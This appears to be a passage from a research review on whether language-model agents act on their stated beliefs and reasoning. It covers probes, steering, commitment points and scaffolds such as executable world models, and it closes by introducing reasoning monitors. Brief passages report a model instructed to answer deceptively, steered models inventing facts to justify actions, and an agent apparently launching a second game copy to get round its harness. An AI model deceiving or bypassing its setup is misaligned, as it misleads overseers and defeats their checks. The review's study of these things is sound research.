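A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself, even if the model's activations don't represent the belief. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes an earlier check in which researchers gave words arbitrary labels and found that probes could often learn those too, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence. Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the raw input. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that researchers need such baselines before they can call something a representation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) also requires that the probe's answer reverse when a small edit to the input reverses the correct answer, and that random directions in the activations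 perform at chance.

The other worry is that the model computes the information but doesn't use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes cases where the model output a wrong value but a probe recovered the correct one 74% of the time. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes how to test for use by removing the information from the activations. If the model uses the information, performance should drop when researchers remove it, drop more than when they remove the same amount of random information, and recover when they put it back. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, removal is imperfect in practice, which makes any change in behaviour harder to interpret. Researchers can instead copy the relevant part of the activations from one input to another and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

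Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that the parts of a model's activations that a probe relies on can differ greatly from those that affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False" and examined a probe for truth. They split the activations into thousands of components, called features, and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing shared features changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

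The researchers selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so those features were bound to matter more. The weak effect of the probe's other features is more useful, because it suggests that steering along a probe's weights can partly miss the features a model uses. Sobotka and colleagues steered along their own probe's weights and may have partly missed those features, so the weak effect they found is limited evidence that beliefs have little influence on moves.

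They reply that the payoff result involves no steering, and that the models could have played better with information that was available when they chose their moves. That is true, but the history in the prompt was nearly as good a source of information about the opponent's strategy as the activations. The result shows that the models missed an opportunity, which they could have done without forming a belief and then acting against it.

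A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing some activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. So Llama may have used the opponent's type even where the probe could hardly read it.

### Testing reported beliefs without a probe

Researchers can also use a model's outputs alone to check whether its reported belief accounts for its decisions. Yamin and colleagues gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. If the reported probability reflects everything the model considered about the disease, knowing the decision as well shouldn't help predict who is ill. It did help, so the models' decisions reflected information missing from their reports,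 though the difference was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each case. The cases covered kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They then inferred the single degree of belief that best explained the answers. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the rest. In weak models, it predicted them much less well. The large gaps between reported and decoded beliefs in the strategic games may therefore be partly specific to older models, although one-off decisions are also easier than repeated play.

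Smolin and Wilder also had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked the model for a probability several times. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning, so the reasoning may help form the belief the model then reports.

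## When during the reasoning the action is settled

Written reasoning can shape an action only if the model hasn't already settled on one. The reasoning swaps in the file-lock task showed that an agent will follow text it is given, but they didn't show when an agent makes its choice in an ordinary run. To find out, researchers try to read the model's preferred choice before and during its reasoning. In several studies they could predict the choice very early, and models often kept writing long after their preference had stopped changing. But the preference often formed during the first part of the reasoning, and new text could still reverse it.

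### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

The choice of whether to call a tool is convenient to study because it has only two outcomes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Therefore I am. I Think*, using two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave each model a user's request and a list of tools, and sometimes no tool on the list fitted the request. They recorded the model's activations just before it wrote its first word of reasoning, then trained a linear probe on those activations to predict whether it would call a tool.

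Each probe's score is how often it rated a case that ended in a tool call higher than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of requests. Probes applied about 5% of the way through the reasoning did worse, while those applied at the end were almost perfect. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, either the model changed its decision while reasoning or the early probe was wrong.

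The researchers then tried to change the choice by steering. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations in cases with a tool call and in cases without one, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model worked. According to the abstract, this flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests. In the detailed results, the range is 11 to 79% at the strongest settings with reasoning switched on. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

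In one case, a user asked to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the song, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

Such rationalisation was common when steering pushed a model into a call. Two other models compared the steered responses with the normal ones, and on one set of requests they agreed on a label for 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, settings or user intentions, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B away from a call, its flips more often came with long hesitation. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it deliberated over whether the city name needed a state after it and finally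 asked the user for more details.

These flips don't show that the model chose before it reasoned. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the steering direction from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout the reply, so steering could have changed the reasoning and, through it, the action. Qwen3-4B's results suggest this, since the strongest steering flipped 26 to 62% of its decisions when it reasoned and only 18 to 29% when it did not. However, reasoning also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

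*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-option questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Probes applied before the reasoning scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy the most. Steering also flipped many answers, and one steered model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

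### Why an early prediction does not prove a fixed decision

The choice may be predictable from the request alone, since a model usually won't call a tool when none on the list fits. One of the two sets of requests mixed simple requests that a tool could handle with requests that no tool fitted, and the main results on tool calls include no comparison with a classifier trained only on the text.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compared how well a probe could predict an agent's decision before and after the agent reasoned. The agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B reasoned, the probe scored 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 for a classifier given only the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. The decision therefore seems to have formed during the reasoning, although the later score may partly reflect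 a conclusion the model had already written.

An early prediction can also be right because the outcome of the reasoning is predictable. Someone who knows that 17 × 24 is 408 can predict a careful pupil's answer, but the pupil still has to work it out.

During the reasoning, a probe may pick up only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes on the same activations, taken just before a model mentioned a wrong option. One probe predicted the option the model was about to mention, and the other predicted its final answer. On a synthetic reasoning task, the probes identified Qwen3.5-4B's next option 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance) but its final answer only 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance). A probe for the final answer did well one token before the model first wrote that answer in its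 conclusion, but no better than chance sixteen tokens before.

Han and colleagues also found a case where a probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option. They tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge exam questions, using a probe that could draw on all of the preceding text. The probe often identified the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task and probe all differed from the first experiment, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. Information about the answer can evidently exist early, but even a strong reading of it doesn't show when the model committed to that answer.

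### Interrupting an agent in a grid world

A more direct method is to interrupt the model and make it choose. Okcu and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b in their grid world, where the agent must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The agent sees the whole 9-by-9 grid and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. On each turn it reasons and then moves left, right, up or down. A program can compute which moves lie on a shortest route.

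The researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, added text that forced an answer, and recorded the probability the model gave to each move. They defined the commitment point as the earliest cutoff after which the most probable move never changes. The analysis covers 1,276 decisions and 98,310 forced answers.

The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before then. The move that the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 0.25 for a uniform guess, and 0.92 over the final quarter. Part of the early preference was a bias towards "right". Before any reasoning, the eventual move had a probability of 0.66 when it was "right" but 0.14 when it was "up" or "down".

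So this agent's preference usually settled during its reasoning rather than before it, and the agent then wrote a median of 524 more tokens. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the agent committed to the move in writing. The forced choice had nearly always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens. The agent's announcement of a move is therefore a poor guide to when it began to prefer that move.

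A commitment point is identifiable only in hindsight, though. Every sequence of preferences has a last change, so every decision has a commitment point by definition, even if the agent was wavering at random. In 8.9% of cases where the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference still changed at least once afterward. Preferences settled gradually. The chance of a change at the next interruption fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

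The agent also did more than repeat itself after the commitment point. Sentences that read or reconstructed the grid fell from 68% of the text to 29%, while sentences that worked on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. The agent may have been checking a route it already favoured, and it might have changed its mind if the check had failed.

### Changes of preference without a change of belief

For 46 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's beliefs during its reasoning. After each sentence, they used separate prompts to ask whether there was a wall on each of the agent's four sides, whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions. At least one of the six answers changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in only 14 of these cases (2.1%).

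The agent's preference also sometimes got worse while these beliefs stayed accurate. In 161 cases, the preferred move changed from one on a shortest route to one that was not, and in 66 of these all six answers remained correct. Around the commitment point, the model became slightly more certain of its answers but hardly more accurate (82.8% before and 83.0% after).

This shows that the agent rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected one of these six facts. But all six were visible in the prompt, and knowing them isn't enough to find a route. An agent might change direction because it has noticed that a corridor is a dead end or that it needs the key first, and none of the six questions would detect that. In half of the 682 changes, the agent switched between two good moves or between two bad ones. The 2.1% is therefore weak evidence about whether a hypothesis in the reasoning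 causes the move.

The answers had some relation to what the agent did next. Adding them to a predictor based on the agent's recent preferences made it somewhat better at forecasting when a good preference would soon turn into a bad one.

### Splitting regret into two parts

A bad move can come from uncertainty about the situation or from a failure to act on one's best guess about it. Okcu and colleagues separate the two by splitting expected regret, the value an agent can expect to lose compared with someone who knows the true state:

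expected regret = R + I

R = value of the best single action given the belief − value of the chosen action

I = value of choosing after learning the true state − value of the best single action given the belief

All the values are averages over the states the agent considers possible. R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the action the belief favours. I is the value of information, the further gain if the agent could learn the true state before choosing.

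Suppose an agent believes it is in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.4. Action A is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action B is worth the reverse. The agent chooses B, which has an expected value of 0.4. The best single action is A, which has an expected value of 0.6, and an agent that knew the state could always get 1. So R is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, I is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the expected regret is 0.6.

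In the grid world, the beliefs come from probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. The researchers inferred the value of each state from the agent's own moves, on the assumption that it tends to move to states it values. They compared the moves that the agent made after reasoning with moves they forced from it before any reasoning, in 3,194 decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
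|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's move matched the decoded belief better, but the belief had become less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the agent a clearer picture of its situation.

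However, the same pattern can appear when the agent's belief becomes less certain but its action doesn't change. In the two-state example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to state 1 and 0.1 to state 2, and chooses B. R is then 0.8, I is 0.1 and the expected regret is 0.9. If the probabilities shift to 0.6 and 0.4 and the agent still chooses B, R falls to 0.2, I rises to 0.4 and the expected regret falls to 0.6. These changes go in the same direction as those in the table, but the agent is no more likely to act on its belief than before.

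The flattening may also come from the probe. On states it had not seen in training, the position probe found the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, although the model could see the grid throughout. The researchers also fitted the inferred values separately to the moves before and after reasoning. The values predicted the later moves better (45.2% against 29.2%), which would tend to make those moves look closer to the best ones. The fall in R is therefore only suggestive evidence that reasoning helps the agent act on its beliefs.

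### Editing the text and editing the activations

The causal experiments in the grid world give a clearer result. Okcu and colleagues paired the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the agent gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move on that grid 0.13 to 0.17. This held whether the researchers used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning. Telling the agent to disregard mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

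The result for the shortest excerpts is surprisingly strong, since in ordinary runs the eventual move has a probability of only about 0.35 that early in the reasoning. The chosen pairs may not have been typical decisions. The excerpts may also have worked mainly by misdescribing the grid, because most of the agent's early sentences are about where things are.

In another experiment, the researchers added a single sentence stating that the agent's second choice was the correct move. They also tried to change the move by editing the activations for the last 12 or fewer tokens of the reasoning:

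| Intervention | Choices redirected to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Sentence, eventual move's probability below 0.7 | 100% |
| Sentence, probability 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| Sentence, probability 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| Sentence, probability 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Steering towards a move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Copying a small part of the activations from another decision | 0% |
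| Copying all the activations in the window | 20.8% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time, so most of the effect came from what the added sentence stated. The agent was harder to redirect when it strongly preferred a move, but the added sentence usually redirected it even when that move had a probability of 0.95 or more.

The two kinds of intervention are not equally strong tests. The sentence names a move just before the forced answer, so the model only has to repeat it. The sentence also states a conclusion rather than a hypothesis about the grid, and the model had no chance to reject it in further reasoning. The activation edits covered a short stretch of text, and the model could still use everything before it. The researchers chose this stretch because a probe could measure how decided the model was there, which is different from measuring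 which move it preferred.

Okcu and colleagues accept that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information in those activations. The experiments on tool calls and two-option questions had much larger effects, probably in part because the researchers steered the model throughout its reply.

### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a choice settles depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning: a probe, a forced answer, and a separate model that read the reasoning and named an answer only if the text supported one. On general-knowledge exam questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate long before the separate model could identify the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved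 together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

In 215 of 522 exam responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence throughout. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model went through the four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, but the gap between the probe and the reader shows only that the researchers could predict the answer before the text revealed it, not that the model was pretending. The reader was bound to lag behind at the start because the model had written almost nothing.

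Written changes of mind were at least partly genuine. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in the 215 confident responses as in the rest (0.020 versus 0.045). But they did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction. On the exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write a reconsideration after a shift, while GPT-OSS tended to write one before.

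Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied mathematics, logic and science problems that models could not answer correctly without reasoning. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, and called the sentence that raised its confidence the most the commitment boundary. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It came 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma model and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, the same model that settled about halfway through in the grid world.

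gpt-oss-20b's confidence usually rose abruptly, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the next largest. The grid-world preferences settled more gradually, but the two studies define commitment differently. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they kept only problems on which the full reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence, which makes a large jump more likely.

They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its original answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed, but had no intact copy when the earlier numbers were changed. The later text also had some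 influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning contains substantially more logical flaws when the model is confident too early than when its confidence builds gradually. It also finds that larger models are more prone to premature confidence before any reinforcement learning.

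In a multi-step task, an agent could also settle on one interpretation early and stop responding to new evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B as it answered HotpotQA questions by searching. They ran each question ten times and compared the activations at the fourth step. On questions where the activations were more similar across runs, the number of steps varied less (a correlation of −0.35). But most of this correlation disappeared when they controlled for how similar the retrieved texts were, and activations were about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right. The measure can show that repeated runs are alike, but not that the agent stopped responding to new evidence in any one of them.

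### How a settled action can still depend on the text

An action can be settled halfway through the reasoning and still change if someone inserts a sentence or replaces a passage, because the commitment point reflects only what the model itself goes on to write.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers to questions about anachronisms, even though in most cases the models answered these questions about as well without reasoning. Misleading reasoning gives the model a reason to abandon an early preference, which an ellipsis does not.

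The reasoning may also have produced the preference. In the grid world, the agent had typically written half of its reasoning by the commitment point, and a swap replaces that half too. Mendi and Bent found evidence of this influence with a more careful version of the truncation test. Cutting off the reasoning changed many decisions about whether to speak, but replacing all of it with neutral filler changed even more. Keeping the first half of the original text moved decisions back towards those the model made with complete reasoning. This effect was modest but reliable, so the content of the reasoning mattered as well as the presence of some text.

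A stated hypothesis could therefore have produced the agent's preference only if the agent wrote it before the commitment point. A later one may still have helped to keep the preference in place, as a successful check would. Neither the file-lock study nor the grid-world experiments changed an early hypothesis and then let the agent finish its reasoning, so they can't show which hypotheses affected the agent's choice.

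## Systems that make the agent act through a written hypothesis

A designer can try to build the link between hypothesis and action into the system. The agent can write its hypothesis as a program that computes the next move, or enter it in a register that restricts which conclusions the agent may draw. Such a design might make the stated hypothesis a cause of the agent's actions, and it might separately improve the agent's results, but most of the experiments measure only results. Better results can come from extra computation or a useful reminder, and an agent that acts strictly on a wrong hypothesis may do worse than one that ignores it.

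### A theory of the game written as code

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that writes its theory of a game as a Python program. The agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which can edit and run files. In the corridor game, one cycle would go like this:

1. The agent makes some moves, and the system records every screen.
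2. The agent writes or edits its program. One part works out the starting state from the first screen, another updates the state after each action ("if the player is on the red tile, the door opens"), and a third draws the screen that should result.
3. The agent runs a verifier, which replays the recorded actions through the program and compares the predicted screens with the real ones. If the player stood on the red tile and the door stayed shut, the verifier reports a mismatch.
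4. A script that manages the run asks the agent to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
5. The agent runs a planner, which searches the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
6. A plan executor carries out the sequence in the real game and stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction.

When the agent follows all six steps, its move depends on the written hypothesis by construction. If someone changed "red" to "blue" in the program, the same search would return a route to the blue tile. But Rodionov's agent could also send moves straight to the game. It was prompted to use the executor as early as possible, but nothing enforced this. In an older, less secure setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without a theory. The program also doesn't record why the agent thought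 of the red tile, so the account is incomplete even when the move depends on the hypothesis.

With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. The score compares the number of actions the agent took on each completed level (*a*) with a human baseline (*h*):

level score = min(115, 100 × (*h* / *a*)²)

An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 50 scores 25 for that level. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100.

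This first study had no comparison agent, so it can't show that writing the program helped. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes failed because it committed too early to a wrong program and then planned within it. In those runs, the agent may have done badly because it acted on its hypothesis.

### Which parts of the cycle help

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent on the same public games. All four had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third received prompts to simplify it, and the fourth added a fixed program structure, a verifier and a requirement to reproduce the recorded screens exactly. These are the average scores:

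| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program added | Simplification added | Verification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The program alone did not reliably help, and GPT-5.5 did better without it. The full package always scored highest, though sometimes by less than two points. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text-only version. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the small differences could be due to chance.

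The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, completed all 183 levels with either the text-only version or the full package. It scored 95.97 in 10,111 actions with text only and 98.77 in 7,758 actions with the full package, against a human baseline of 17,135 actions. A strong model can therefore play these games well without having to maintain a program.

This ablation is some evidence that the full package improves results. It provides little evidence about whether the hypothesis caused the moves, because every version wrote a hypothesis. The text-only agent could also write and run short scripts. The plan executor was still in the workspace, but no prompt mentioned it, and the managing script did not check how the program contributed to any move. The agent may have planned with its program, or it may have noticed a visual clue while fixing a mismatch and then chosen its moves without the program.

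### Four policies in Tycho

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, made the program optional. In Tycho, one agent, the actor, makes every move. Under some policies, a second agent, the builder, writes the program and recommends actions. The researchers ran four policies with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games:

| Policy | Score | Levels completed | Predictions that matched the next screen |
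|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning, no program | 79.07 | 157 | – |
| The actor may write a program | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% |
| The actor may call the builder | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% |
| Failed verification calls the builder automatically | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% |

Letting the actor call the builder raised the score by 9.42 points over direct reasoning, at about the same cost. Resampling the games gave a 95% interval of 4.0 to 15.8 points for this gain. Each policy had only one run, so the interval doesn't account for chance differences between runs. The differences among the three policies with a program could easily depend on which games were in the set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 later used the same builder policy, and each scored 100 on the public games.

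Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but not the best score. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough for good play, because the agent also has to identify the goal and use the program well. But their comparison exaggerates the contrast between accuracy and score. The automatic policy failed to finish seven games, five of them because it ran out of model calls, many of which it had used for repairs. The accuracy measure is also strict. It counts a whole prediction as wrong if a single cell is wrong, even though a program that draws a move counter incorrectly can still find a good route. By the end of the runs with the optional builder, the programs matched only 46% of screens but 97% of the cells they predicted.

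### Whether the actor followed the program

Tycho's actor may bypass the program, so the written theory isn't always the one it acts on. Lehmann and colleagues counted how often the actor made exactly the move that the builder had just recommended:

| Run | Recommendations | Followed exactly | All moves in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional builder, Opus 4.8 | 68 | 35 (51%) | 10,354 |
| Automatic repair, Opus 4.8 | 970 | 552 (57%) | 9,442 |
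| Optional builder, GPT-5.6 Sol | 644 | 634 (98%) | 7,766 |
| Optional builder, Opus 5 | 129 | 109 (84%) | 6,641 |

With Opus 4.8, the actor departed from the advice almost half the time, though it often chose the recommended type of action but clicked somewhere else. This count includes only moves made straight after a recommendation, which were a small share of all moves. On the other moves, the actor may have been continuing an earlier plan or choosing for itself.

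Even GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% agreement doesn't show that the actor depended on the advice. The builder and the actor read the same record of the game, and the builder starts from beliefs the actor gives it, so the actor might have made the same moves without advice. In a detailed audit of one game, the actor followed all 38 recommendations, but Lehmann and colleagues note that this doesn't show what it would have done without the advice.

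One hypothesis in that game did clearly fail a test. Touching a certain tile turned a shape that the agent had encoded as 179 into 461, and the tile's pattern encoded 282. Since 179 + 282 = 461, the agent proposed in its notes that the tile adds its number to the shape's. With addition modulo 512, the next contact should have given 231. It gave 413, and the agent eventually replaced the rule with a table of shapes that was correct for every valid shape in the game.

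The closest thing to a comparison of two hypotheses comes from a game with pistons. The program modeled every piston as extending downward, and a search of all 6,888 reachable states found no way to finish the level. The agent then considered that each piston might extend away from the surface holding it. With this rule, the search found a route whose first move also tested the rule, and the agent finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132. The plan clearly depended on the written rule. However, the agent itself changed the rule after studying the board, so the same observation could have influenced its moves directly.

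In another game, the agent acted on its written hypotheses but completed no levels in 314 actions, while the automatic-repair policy completed all eight. The program reproduced the observed moves exactly, but the agent had never finished a level and had to guess the goal. It took a series of guesses from a display on the screen, such as a horizontal row of coloured blocks, then planned a route to each and carried out the plans. Its actions closely matched its stated goals, so the poor result doesn't indicate a weak link between hypothesis and action.

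A researcher could test the link directly by changing one rule or the goal in the program, leaving the actor's notes and history unchanged, and seeing whether the actor's next move changes. Neither Rodionov nor Lehmann and colleagues report such a test.

### A register of hypotheses and beliefs

Many hypotheses are hard to write as simulations. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which keeps hypotheses in words but restricts how the agent may revise them. Takahara and Mizoguchi tested it on questions about materials, such as which crystal structure is most stable for each compound in a family under a fixed computer model of atomic forces, and why.

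A register records each hypothesis as a statement, along with the probability the agent gives it and a permanent log. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a computed result, it must also certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. In one run, the agent proposed a hypothesis at 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a result and then marked it as refuted.

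Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with a planning-style agent, running each three times with GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools. They classified each step as proposing, testing, judging or revising a hypothesis, recording evidence, or updating a belief. The planning-style agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on belief updates. When the agent using the protocol moved from recording evidence to a different kind of step, it updated a belief 78% of the time.

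Part of this difference comes from the counting method. Under the protocol, the agent updates a belief by calling a tool that changes a number. The comparison agent had no such tool and would have had to volunteer the update in prose. The comparison shows that the protocol gets agents to record their beliefs, but it doesn't support either of the larger claims, because Takahara and Mizoguchi do not compare the quality of the two agents' final answers or test whether a recorded belief affects which experiment the agent runs next.

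The register also leaves the agent free to run any experiment at any time. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis. More capable models used the protocol more fully, which is consistent with Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that scaffolds explain little of agents' performance.

The agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so it could decide on a verdict first and then choose a probability to match. Hypotheses that it formed by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was later overturned, which could mean that the agent judged well or that it didn't test the hypotheses it favoured rigorously enough. A researcher could check whether the probabilities affect the agent's actions by changing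 a recorded 0.16 to 0.6 and seeing whether the agent resumes testing that hypothesis.

### Telling the agent that the rule has changed

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, studied a task in which a correct hypothesis becomes wrong partway through. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has five objects, A to E, and a detector that certain combinations activate. At first, A and B together activate it. After a set number of activations, the rule changes without warning, and in the hardest version only C, D and E together activate the detector. The agent has to name the right objects and the type of rule.

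One version of the agent had no scaffold. Another had a graph of four stages, with instructions to test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify the answer. The third also had monitors. For the changing rule, a smaller model rated from 0 to 10 how clearly a rule that used to work had stopped working. At 6 or above, the system told the agent that "the causal rule appears to have changed" and added a stage with instructions for retesting the objects. Each version played 50 episodes of the hardest task:

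| | Correct, all episodes | Correct, eligible episodes | Answered too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 70% | 73.3% | 14% |
| Stages | 68% | 93.9% | 28% |
| Stages and monitors | 90% | 95.3% | 6% |

The stages improved answers in "eligible" episodes, where the agent activated the detector again after the change. But more agents answered "too early", meaning they reached the change but answered without another activation, so overall accuracy did not rise. The result for eligible episodes is also based on only 30 and 33 cases, which the researchers selected by what the agents did during the task.

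The ablation of the monitors comes closer to a causal test than the others do, because the system supplies a hypothesis from outside and the agent's behaviour changes. The share of early answers fell from 28% to 6%. But the researchers wrote the monitors in advance, so the result shows that an agent responds to a hypothesis it is given, not that it acts on its own hypotheses. The notice also included instructions to retest, so the hypothesis may not account for the whole drop. The poker study has a similar problem, because its instruction to apply a rule mechanically combined several changes.

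Alderete and colleagues describe the agents that answered too early as having seen no evidence of the change. But the researchers count only activations, so this group would also include an agent that tried A and B again, saw the detector stay dark and still answered "A and B". For that agent, the notice would have corrected a failure to revise its hypothesis.

They also call the notice a necessary condition for adapting, because every monitored agent that adapted had received it first. But the agent without a scaffold received no notice and still gave the right answer in 73.3% of eligible episodes. The monitor probably tends to fire when the evidence is clear enough for the agent to detect the change on its own.

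A correct hypothesis did not always help. In another condition, the right objects activated the detector only 70% of the time. The monitor for chance effects fired in 77% of these episodes, yet accuracy was 73.3% with the full scaffold and 76.7% without one. Alderete and colleagues think the agent knew the results were random but had no method for weighing repeated trials.

### A check that the agent cannot skip

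The agents in the studies above could all ignore the written hypothesis. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes E-Ledger, a system for office workflows with a check that the agent can't bypass. When the agent proposes an action, a program containing the organisation's policies approves it, requests more information or blocks it. A ledger stores hidden rules of the environment. Before a suspected rule enters the ledger, another agent tests it by taking actions in a fresh copy of the environment.

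In one example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee silently changes the equipment's priority, which makes a later transfer violate policy. If the ledger records this effect, the check can account for the new priority and block the transfer, which could otherwise pass. The written hypothesis can therefore affect the outcome even if the agent proposing the action ignores it.

Gao and colleagues report that the complete system, including its method for learning hidden rules, safely completed 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks than the strongest competing method across four models. This supports the claim about results, but the causal link between the written rules and the agent's actions comes from the design. That link is narrower than in a game planner because the check can stop an action but doesn't choose among the permitted ones. The check also relies on a language model to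 pick out the relevant facts from the ledger, so a rule in the ledger can still fail to block an action it prohibits.

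## What monitors can learn from an agent's reasoning

When no built-in check controls an agent's actions, its supervisors often rely on a monitor, which is a person or a second model that reads the transcript and looks for bad behaviour. The monitor needs reasoning that lets it predict or detect this behaviour, even if the reasoning doesn't show what caused an action. Researchers call this property of the reasoning monitorability.

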